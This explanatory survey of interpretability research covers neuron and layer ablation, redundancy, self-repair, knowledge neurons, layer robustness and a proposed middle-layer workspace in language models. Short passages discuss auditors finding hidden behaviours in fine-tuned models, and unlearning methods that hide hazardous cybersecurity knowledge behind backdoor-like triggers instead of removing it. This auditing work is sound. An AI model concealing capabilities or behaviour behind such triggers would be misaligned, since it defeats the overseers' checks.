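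They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Researchers can use a neuron this way even if it isn't a perfect detector of anything, and an imprecise description of it may be good enough, because its changes only need to point to behaviour that researchers can then test directly.

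## Why switching off one neuron often reveals little

Successful steering doesn't show that a model relies on a neuron, so researchers usually test this by ablating the neuron and checking what the model gets wrong. Often it gets almost nothing wrong, even if the neuron has a clear label and an obvious effect on the residual stream. The neuron may still matter, because the result also depends on what value replaces its activation and how the rest of the network responds.

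### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation compares two runs of a model on the same input. In the first, researchers leave the model unchanged and record some measure of its behaviour, such as the score for the correct next word. In the second, they replace one neuron's activation with another value, let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record the measure again. They then average the difference over many inputs.

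To switch off a neuron, researchers replace its activation with zero, its average activation, or its activation on a different input (called resampling). Suppose a neuron's activation is about 4 on most text and 10 on a passage about ships, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "ship". On the passage about ships, the neuron contributes 5 points.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in the score for "ship" |
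|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Average over ordinary text | 4 | −3 |
| Resampled from a passage about trains | 3 | −3.5 |
| Resampled from another passage about ships | 9 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation also removes the 2 points that the neuron adds to almost any text. Later layers were trained with that steady contribution, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to ships. Mean ablation keeps the steady contribution and removes only the difference specific to this passage. Resampling has the advantage of using a value the neuron takes on some actual input, but the result can depend on which input is chosen. For example, a value taken from the second ship passage would lead someone to conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

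Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can do more damage than setting it to zero. If a neuron has an activation of 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two methods in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they removed more units, using averages did significantly more damage than using zero, so they used zero in their other experiments. A claim that a neuron is or isn't important is hard to interpret without the replacement value.

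### Two neurons that do the same job

Suppose neurons A and B each add 3 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score is at least 2.

| Neurons removed | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | correct |
| A | 3 | correct |
| B | 3 | correct |
| A and B | 0 | wrong |

Suppose a model gets an answer right only because of two neurons, and either one is enough without the other. Removing just one of them doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that both are unimportant. Single ablations show only that the model can do without each neuron while the other is intact.

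Recording the score instead of counting correct answers would help, because switching off one neuron lowers the score from 6 to 3. Probabilities can still hide most of this drop. If the score is the correct answer's lead over a single alternative, the softmax gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8% with both neurons, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing the first neuron lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points and removing the second lowers it by about 45, although both neurons do exactly the same thing.

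Removing neurons in groups can help, but there are too many groups to try them all. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and testing pairs may not be enough because a fact might have more than one backup. Researchers therefore need other evidence to choose the groups. Arora and colleagues used attribution. They also measured completeness, which in effect tests for backups outside the circuit, and found little sign of any for subject-verb agreement.

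Some training methods encourage redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the information in one direction to several others. When they trained small networks with dropout rates of 10% to 30%, the networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels. This fits their suggestion that dropout encourages only as many copies as are needed to withstand it.

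### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Many of the best-known neurons are selective, meaning that they respond much more to one kind of input than to others. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more than the rest. For each unit, they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. The score is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

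Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and measured how much the network's error increased. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. They warned that studying highly selective units might therefore be misleading.

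They also found that networks that generalize well depend less on any one unit. Among 200 networks with the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images tolerated the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Removing one neuron from a network that generalizes well may therefore normally have little effect, whatever the neuron does.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a 50-point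 loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in the last filter layer, switching off that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the worst result among 365 classes is partly luck, and each class had only 200 test images. But luck wouldn't explain why the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the unit responded to. For the waterfall unit, they included fountains and hot springs as well as waterfalls.

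Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The two studies therefore agree, and the lesson is to measure a neuron's effect on the inputs it responds to. Someone who checked only whether Llama's average loss rose would probably miss a neuron that responds to a single town.

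A network's accuracy on a class can depend heavily on a small group of units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

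*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar test on a larger scene classifier, VGG-16, which has 512 units in its last filter layer. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. The test was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Units removed from the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
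|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so the drop isn't just a result of picking units that happened to matter for the test images. Removing the top 20 barely changed the network's accuracy over all 365 classes. With only those 20 left, the network could still recognize ski resorts but named the right scene out of 365 only 2.1% of the time. The units with the clearest labels tended to be important to many classes. The snow unit, for example, could help with any winter scene.

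*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units as important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. But the last group could include units with backups, like A and B.

These experiments also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that an ablation shows only how a finished network performs without a unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that the network was trained with the unit present. To get around this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In follow-up work, they found that less selective networks were more robust to natural kinds of image corruption. A trained network can thus depend on its bed unit for bedrooms even if another network could learn to do the same job as well or better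 without one.

### Removing trees and adding doors

In a network that generates images, an ablation changes the picture, so its effect is easier to see. The researchers who ran the ski resort test also examined a generator trained on photographs of churches. They found the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the positions of trees, and set those units to zero. Across 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

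The researchers learned more about the units' role by switching them on. They forced 20 units associated with doors to high activations at a chosen position. On a building, this produced a door whose size and style suited the wall, but on a tree or in the sky it almost never produced one. So these units help draw a door, but other parts of the network determine whether a door can go there. A researcher who had tested the units only on trees would have concluded that they did nothing.

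Nearly half of the tree area remained after the removal of the 20 units, which suggests that other units also draw trees. Similarly, in a generator trained on kitchens, a unit for windows was usually more active when the picture had a large window, but the network often drew large windows without it. The researchers suggest that other units could draw them too.

### Neurons that seem to store facts

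Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for small groups of neurons behind individual facts. They had BERT fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each of its 36,864 MLP neurons by

attribution = a × ∫ P′(αa) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

where a is the neuron's normal activation and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Adding up a rate of change gives the total change, so the exact value of this formula is P(a) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron goes to zero. The formula is therefore a zero ablation in another form, and it has the same weakness. A neuron with a perfect backup scores zero.

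For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only those that recurred across many wordings of the same fact, to exclude neurons that responded to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, across 27,738 facts. They adjusted the cutoff for recurrence until the average was between two and five, so the average doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

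Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by only 1.5%. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none of the chosen neurons. The neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, than on texts that mentioned only the first half. These results are good evidence that the neurons help BERT produce the answer. But a 29% reduction would take a probability of 50% down to about 35%, which may still leave "Dublin" as the top answer.

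*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that such edits had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred. The researchers also applied the same search to grammar. One BERT neuron had a high score for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those", so the method located grammatical number as precisely as it had located facts. The neurons it found also reflected superficial cues, such as which words often occur together. The researchers argue that MLP blocks store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

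The grammar result suggests that "knowledge neuron" is an overstatement, though it doesn't rule out neurons for facts, since a model could have both kinds. The method finds neurons that make a particular word more likely. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever "Ireland" and "capital" are nearby would qualify, even if it represented little about Ireland.

Researchers can test whether an edit changes a fact or only a phrase by checking what should follow from it. Niu and colleagues did this for ROME, a 2022 method that rewrites the weights of one MLP block. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. And a model that links dentists to treating toothaches should also link them to treating tooth pain. ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which edits carried over to new wordings about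 90% of the time but to simple consequences only about 50% of the time. For example, after an edit that changes where someone studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should give Boston, not Dublin, as the city where they studied.

Others have kept looking for such neurons with different selection methods. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. Of the methods it compares, the one that did the least damage to other knowledge was also less effective at suppressing the target fact. The paper suggests that the neurons this method selected weren't closely tied to any particular fact. If switching off a neuron leaves other knowledge intact, the neuron may just have little effect overall.

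Finding where a model seems to store a fact doesn't reveal where to edit it. Causal tracing, the method used in developing ROME, begins by adding noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer produces the answer. Researchers then restore the original activations in one layer at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. If a layer that restores a lot is where the fact is stored, it should be a good place for an edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a layer restored and how well an edit there worked. Tracing identifies where information about the old answer passes through, but an edit in another layer can still work if it writes a new answer into the residual stream strongly enough to override the old one.

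### When later layers compensate

Neurons A and B were both active before the ablation, but a model can also change what it does after one, because every later layer receives a different input. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one attention layer of a language model while it was recalling a fact, later attention layers partly compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally reduced the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't have been the cause.

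Suppose that neuron A adds 4 points to the score for "Austin", and a later depletion neuron subtracts half of that score, leaving 2. Without A, the score is 0, so the later neuron subtracts nothing. Removing A therefore lowers the final score by only 2 points, although A directly adds 4. The later neuron appears to compensate for A's removal, but it follows the same rule in both cases.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that neurons of this kind account for some of the compensation. They removed single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention block, from several families of models. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

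Another part came from the final rescaling of the residual stream. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 towards the right answer, half of it from one head, and a perpendicular component of 8. Its length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the component towards the answer 0.6. Removing the head leaves components of 3 and 8, and a length of about 8.5. The component towards the answer is then 0.35 after rescaling, rather than the 0.3 it would be if the stream were still divided by 10. About a sixth of the loss disappears even though no neuron or head compensates for it.

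These two studies removed attention layers and heads, which usually contribute far more than a single neuron, so we can't infer from them how much compensation to expect for a neuron. But the same mechanisms apply to anything that adds to the residual stream. Researchers can look for compensation by comparing a neuron's direct contribution to the final score with the effect of removing it. A large gap, such as a direct contribution of 4 points to "Austin" but a drop of only 2 after removal, means that later parts of the model respond to the removal.

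### A single weight that ruins a model

Redundancy has exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Mengxia Yu and colleagues (2024) found that setting one weight to zero could leave a model with billions of weights unable to write sensible text. Llama-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose roughly a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage.

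The weight is one entry in the output vector of a neuron in an early MLP block. It produces an extremely large value in one coordinate of the residual stream, and later layers carry that value forward. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the".

Removing this weight damages the model's answers about ships, capitals and every other subject. An ablation can therefore show that a part is indispensable without showing much about what it does.

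### Facts spread over readable neurons

If a model recalls a fact through many neurons, including backups, it could be impossible to understand how it does so by studying neurons one at a time. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap investigated this by tracing how models recall facts and switching off the neurons involved. The facts were distributed over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the facts, and Shone and Dunlap describe several interpretable paths to an answer.

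A fact can be spread over many neurons that are each easy to label, as A and B could be in the earlier example. If ablating a neuron for Texas doesn't stop a model from answering "Austin", the neuron's label may still be right, because the model may also have a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

It doesn't make facts easy to remove, however. Researchers would still have to find and change many neurons, and a neuron for a related concept probably helps the model recall many other facts. Suppressing every neuron for Texas to erase its capital would also damage what the model knows about Houston. "Related" is also a loose standard, since almost any neuron for places or government is related to a state capital. A convincing test would check whether the neurons on a path are more closely related to the fact than other neurons active on the same prompt.

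Even when a model stops giving an answer, it may still contain the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public versions of models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when a trigger is present. Comparing neurons before and after the unlearning showed part of how the knowledge was hidden, which testing the answers alone would not have revealed.

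## What single layers do, and why their roles overlap

Researchers try to assign roles to whole layers as well as to single neurons. This has worked best for image networks, where early layers respond to simple patterns and later ones to objects. Language models show a similar trend, but their layers' roles overlap so much that a model can often work without one of them.

### From edges to objects in image networks

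Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus gave the best-known account of what layers do in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014). They studied a network based on AlexNet, with five filter layers, by taking the images that activated a neuron most strongly and tracing the activation back to the pixels responsible. Barez and colleagues summarize the result by saying that early layers detected edges and deeper layers detected increasingly complex patterns. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses.

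The design partly guarantees this order. A neuron in the first layer with a three-by-three filter responds to only nine pixels. A neuron in the next layer with a filter of the same size responds to an area of five by five pixels, and after ten such layers the area is still only 21 by 21. An early neuron therefore can't detect a whole dog unless the dog is tiny in the image. But the design doesn't force late neurons to respond to objects instead of textures.

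The pattern holds fairly well in later convolutional networks. Bau and colleagues' automatic labels were mostly colours and textures in early layers, with more objects and parts in later ones, and Cammarata describes his retrained InceptionV1 as broadly legible at every depth. However, texture can still decide the final answer, even in a network whose late layers contain object detectors. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the network's answer matched one of the two, it matched the texture about 78% of the time.

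Amin Ghiasi and colleagues found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) that vision transformers also progress from simple patterns to objects. But attention can combine information from opposite corners of an image even in the first layer, so early neurons don't have to respond to only a small area. The layers of vision transformers also differ less from each other than those of ResNets. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Maithra Raghu and colleagues measured how similarly two layers represent the same images. Early and late layers formed distinct groups in ResNets, while similarity was much more even across the layers of vision transformers. Transformer blocks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. When the researchers trained a transformer without the skip connection in one block, the layers before that block were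 much less similar to those after it, which suggests that skip connections help make the roles of layers overlap.

### Every layer adds to a sum

Transformers have skip connections around every block. Let h₀ be the residual stream at the start, and let f₁ and f₂ be the updates that two layers compute. Leaving aside the information that attention brings in from other positions, the stream after each layer is

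h₁ = h₀ + f₁(h₀)

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

The first layer's update is still there after the second layer, which also receives it as part of its input. If f₂ treated the two parts of its input separately, we could write

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀) + f₂(f₁(h₀))

The four terms correspond to four paths through the network: around both layers, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Real layers are nonlinear, so the last two terms don't separate this neatly, but the paths still exist. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so a 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion, only one of which goes through every layer.

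Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie developed this view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They studied an image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks with skip connections. More than 95% of its paths went through 19 to 35 blocks. Most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from shorter paths of 10 to 34 layers, or 5 to 17 blocks. Deleting almost any single block barely affected accuracy, although it cut half of the paths. When they deleted a layer from VGG, a network without skip connections, accuracy fell to chance because there was no other path.

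This makes it hard to assign a feature to a layer. If five successive layers each add 1 along a direction that represents French, a probe will detect French more clearly after each one, but there is no single layer at which French appears. A layer's update may also have its main effect through a much later layer that uses it, or directly on the output.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, its influence also depends on how long the stream vector already is. Every block rescales the stream before reading it, so later blocks respond mainly to its direction. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has a length of 10, its direction turns by 27 degrees. If earlier layers have built it up to a length of 50, the same update turns it by only 6 degrees.

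### Rotating the residual stream

One can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does, so the architecture gives no reason to expect each coordinate to have its own meaning. If each coordinate did, researchers could describe a layer by the coordinates it changes.

Let R be any rotation. We replace the stream h with Rh and rotate every neuron's weight vectors g, u and w in the same way. A rotation doesn't change dot products, so

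(Rg)·(Rh) = g·h

and similarly for u. The neuron's activation a is therefore the same as before, and the new stream is

Rh + a(Rw) = R(h + aw)

which is just the old result, rotated. For example, if h is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), their dot product is 3. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), and the dot product is still 3. The matrices of the attention blocks can absorb the rotation too, as can the token vectors at the start and the matrix W_U at the end. The model then gives every token the same score as before, although every coordinate of the stream may have changed.

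Normalization, the rescaling step before each block, needs some care. The common version is

norm(h) = γ × h / √(average of hᵢ²)

where γ is a list of learned numbers, one per coordinate. The square root depends only on the length of h, which a rotation doesn't change. Multiplying by γ does treat the coordinates separately, but the next matrix can include γ in its weights. An older version, used in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Researchers can do this in advance by removing the average from everything that the blocks write to the stream. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, prepared their models in both of these ways. After that, normalization no longer stands in the way of a rotation.

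Yet trained models do have unusual coordinates, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed to the training algorithm Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradient is 4 for one weight and 1 for another, plain gradient descent moves the first weight four times as far, but Adam's first step moves both equally far. Adam would take a different step if we rotated the axes so that the same gradient lay along one of them, because it would then move straight along that axis. The result of training can therefore depend on the axes even if the architecture doesn't. To test this explanation, Caples and Neuhaus trained small language models with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and the unusual coordinates did not appear.

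Some researchers believe the coordinates are also useful for reading features. *Bag of Dims* represents each concept by a pattern of plus and minus signs over the coordinates. In four language models, flipping a concept's signs while the model ran suppressed that concept. Similar patterns identified 11 of 12 broad categories of images in one vision transformer and 9 of 12 in another.

This is weaker evidence for meaningful coordinates than it may seem, because every direction has a sign pattern in any set of axes. In a space of thousands of dimensions, replacing each coordinate of a typical direction with its sign gives a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original. So sign patterns might work almost as well after a random rotation. If they worked much worse, that would be good evidence that training had made the original axes special.

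### Deleting, swapping and shuffling layers

Lad and colleagues measured how much a language model depends on each layer by leaving out one layer at a time, so that the stream passed to the next layer unchanged. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They ran these tests on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were less affected.

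The damage was greatest at the two ends of the network, as the 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also emphasizes. Without the first layer, the models spread their predictions over very many tokens and became useless. Lad and colleagues think of this layer as an extension of the vectors that represent tokens, since every later layer was trained on its output. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

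In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The formula for two layers helps explain this. If the second layer runs first, the result is

h₀ + f₂(h₀) + f₁(h₀ + f₂(h₀))

When two layers are swapped, both still contribute an update, though each calculates it from a different input, whereas a deleted layer contributes nothing. Swapping does serious damage only if one of the layers depends on the other's update. Suppose the stream starts at 10, the first layer always adds 2, and the second adds half of any amount above 10. In the normal order, the stream goes to 12 and then 13. In the reverse order, the second layer adds nothing because the stream isn't above 10 yet, and the result is 12. The order wouldn't matter if the second layer used only a part of the stream that the first didn't change.

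GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, which may be because its developers trained it with dropout or because each of its layers has fewer parameters. The study couldn't separate these causes. The results also don't mean that a model can lose many layers at once. If each of ten deletions preserved 95% of the correct predictions and the effects were independent, the model would keep only about 60% of them. Two layers with the same role could also each seem dispensable when deleted alone, as two redundant neurons can.

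Qi Sun, Marc Pickett and colleagues made larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), mainly to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They skipped several middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them all on the same input and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually, and random order did less damage than reverse order. But replacing the middle layers with copies of the one at the centre was worse than skipping them. The middle layers can evidently use each other's output in almost any order, but they don't all do the same thing. Order mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks that depend mostly on the meaning of a text, possibly because later steps in a calculation need the results of earlier ones.

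With some training, one layer can take over much of its neighbour's work. *SHARP* (2025) stores the MLP weights of only some layers and reuses them in the layers that follow, adding a small set of extra weights to correct the difference. In one arrangement, a 32-layer model stores 18 MLP blocks instead of 32. Replacing every other block this way generally works, according to the paper. When one block replaces those of several layers, the extra weights first need a separate stage of training to imitate each missing layer. This shows that the layers are similar enough for a small correction to make up the difference, but not that they had the same role to begin with, because the extra weights can learn whatever was missing.

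### How well models use their depth

Many middle layers seem dispensable, so larger models may not be using their extra layers well. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts examined this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Relative to the size of the residual stream, layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, and the drop between the halves was fairly abrupt. Skipping a layer in the second half also affected later layers' computations much less than skipping one in the first.

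The researchers then tested whether models build on intermediate results in more layers when a question takes more steps to answer, as a model that used its depth well might. They found no evidence of this. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a larger model from that of a smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 20 would correspond to layer 20 of 40. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers instead of adding new ones at the end. However, it doesn't rule out new computations, because a linear map can miss those that use only a small part of the stream.

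The number of layers a model needs also depends on the input. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference*, found that on some tasks an intermediate layer's prediction was about as good as the final one. They trained a simple classifier to recognize when the model could stop. If a model settles an easy question by layer 20 and a hard one only at layer 30, layer 25 has a different role for each, and a single description of what it does can't fit both.

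### Proposed stages of processing

Lad and colleagues nevertheless think that language models go through four broad stages:

- Detokenization: the first layers combine tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a long word or a first and last name.
- Feature engineering: the model works out properties of the text that may be useful later, without yet settling on a next token.
- Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many neurons each make plausible next tokens more likely.
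- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust how confident the prediction is.

Some evidence supports each stage. Early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later layers do, which fits the idea that early layers assemble words. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. The logit lens, which translates the stream directly into scores for words, showed little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the models. Other studies have shown that probes for properties such as the time and place of an event become much more accurate over these same layers.

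To study the later stages, they sorted neurons by how each neuron's output vector scores every token. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if a few tokens have large positive scores and the rest are near zero, and a suppression neuron if the large scores are negative. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the models and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons then outnumber them in the last layers. Phi, a family of small Microsoft models, has especially many of both, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer.

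Gerstner and Schütze found similar evidence in 12 models, where later layers tend towards neurons that weaken what they detect. But Lad and colleagues' labels work only for simple neurons like those in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, which rarely have strongly negative activations. In a gated neuron, the sign of the activation can reverse the neuron's effect, as it does for the "John" neuron in Llama.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether several late neurons contribute to the same prediction. They trained probes to tell whether the next token would be "ing", using the 32 most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Probes that used several neurons did better than any that used just one, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction, although the probes had the easier task of answering one yes-or-no question while the model has to choose among about 50,000 tokens. The advantage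 of using several neurons fits the finding that removing a layer from this part of the model does little harm, since other layers contain neurons that make the same token more likely.

The evidence for definite borders is much weaker. Lad and colleagues describe the borders as fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once. Their curves are averages over many tokens, so a gradual change could mean that every token passes through the stages slowly, or that different tokens pass through them quickly but at different depths. Studies that use other measures also put the main changes in different places:

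| What changes | Where, as a share of the model's depth | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists from the J-lens become meaningful | about 38% | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Prediction neurons appear | about 50% | Lad and colleagues |
| Layers' relative contributions shrink | about 50% | Csordás and colleagues |
| Prediction neurons are most common | about 85% | Lad and colleagues |
| J-lens lists switch to the next token | about 92% | Gurnee and colleagues |

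Some of the disagreement comes from using different models. But if a few sharp borders affected everything in a model, we would expect these measures to agree more closely.

### Whether layers share a vocabulary

The rotation argument works only if every layer uses the same rotation. Otherwise the skip connections would add vectors from different coordinate systems. The layers must therefore share one coordinate system, but they could still represent the same concept by different directions within it. For example, "John" might be one direction in layer 10 and another in layer 25.

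Earlier studies suggested that such directions drift with depth. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues improved on the logit lens by training a separate linear map for each layer. Each map worked less well the further from its own layer they applied it. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Tim Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a model and found that a given feature was often active in only one layer for a particular token.

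Shone and Dunlap reached a more optimistic conclusion in November 2026. When they moved a neuron's contribution to the stream from its own layer to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. If we move a contribution from layer 10 to layer 20, the layers after 20 still receive it, but the layers in between no longer do. If those layers normally translated the contribution into a new direction for the same concept, the move should change its effect. The result suggests that they mostly leave it unchanged.

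The older findings don't necessarily contradict this. Belrose and colleagues trained their maps to predict the model's final output, so the maps also learn what later layers usually add. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the J-lens at Anthropic, found that lenses trained this way tend to show the answer before the model has reached it. Such a lens might show "eight" for the question about the animal that spins webs, at a layer where the model has only worked out "spider". The map from that layer would then differ from later ones even if the direction for "spider" never changed. Likewise, a feature that is active in only one layer may have disappeared afterwards instead of changing direction.

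Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, however, indicate that the directions change somewhat between layers. They compared how the J-lens directions for different words are arranged in each pair of layers, and found three blocks of layers with similar arrangements: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a few layers at the end. The comparison uses only the similarities between words within a layer, so it can't distinguish layers that use the same directions from layers whose directions are rotated copies of each other. Combined with Shone and Dunlap's result, though, it makes it quite likely that the middle layers use much the same directions, and that the directions change more near the two ends.

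If layers shared a vocabulary, people who study neurons could compare output vectors from different layers directly. For example, they could group a neuron that adds "John" in layer 12 with one that does so in layer 28. Without a shared vocabulary, they would first have to work out how to translate between the layers.

### A shared workspace in the middle layers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the middle layers also share a small store of concepts that many parts of the model can use. They call it a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a few pieces of information at a time available to many specialized processes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the workspace extends from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The J-lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the layers before it, and in the layers after it mostly shows the token the model is about to produce.

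In one example, Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one position in that sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of the sentence. The intermediate result came before the answer, so the layers did the steps in order. This is compatible with what Csordás and colleagues found, because a model can use successive layers for two steps without using more layers for longer problems.

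The layers that carry a concept also make it available to other layers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding single directions into an MLP block and measuring the size of its output. In the middle layers, directions from the J-lens produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. They also found a small group of attention heads that pass such directions on to later tokens. When the researchers inserted a concept into the stream and asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when those heads were switched off.

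The workspace's borders are less certain than its existence. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* relays the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that the researchers drew the borders after seeing the results and that the borders aren't always accurate. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the change at the borders is more gradual in some models, and that it looks sharper than it is because they examined only 25 evenly spaced layers.

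The early border might also come from the lens, which may be unable to read the first third of the model. To check this, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors and gradually changed the proportions. Without using the lens, they measured how close the stream was to what each unblended country would have produced. In early layers, a 40% share of one country put the stream roughly 40% of the way towards it. From about 38% of the depth onwards, the stream was nearly always close to one country or the other. This is good evidence that something changes there, although the test covered only country names. Newer lenses may still move the border. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, for example, includes a technique that other researchers developed to read early layers more faithfully.

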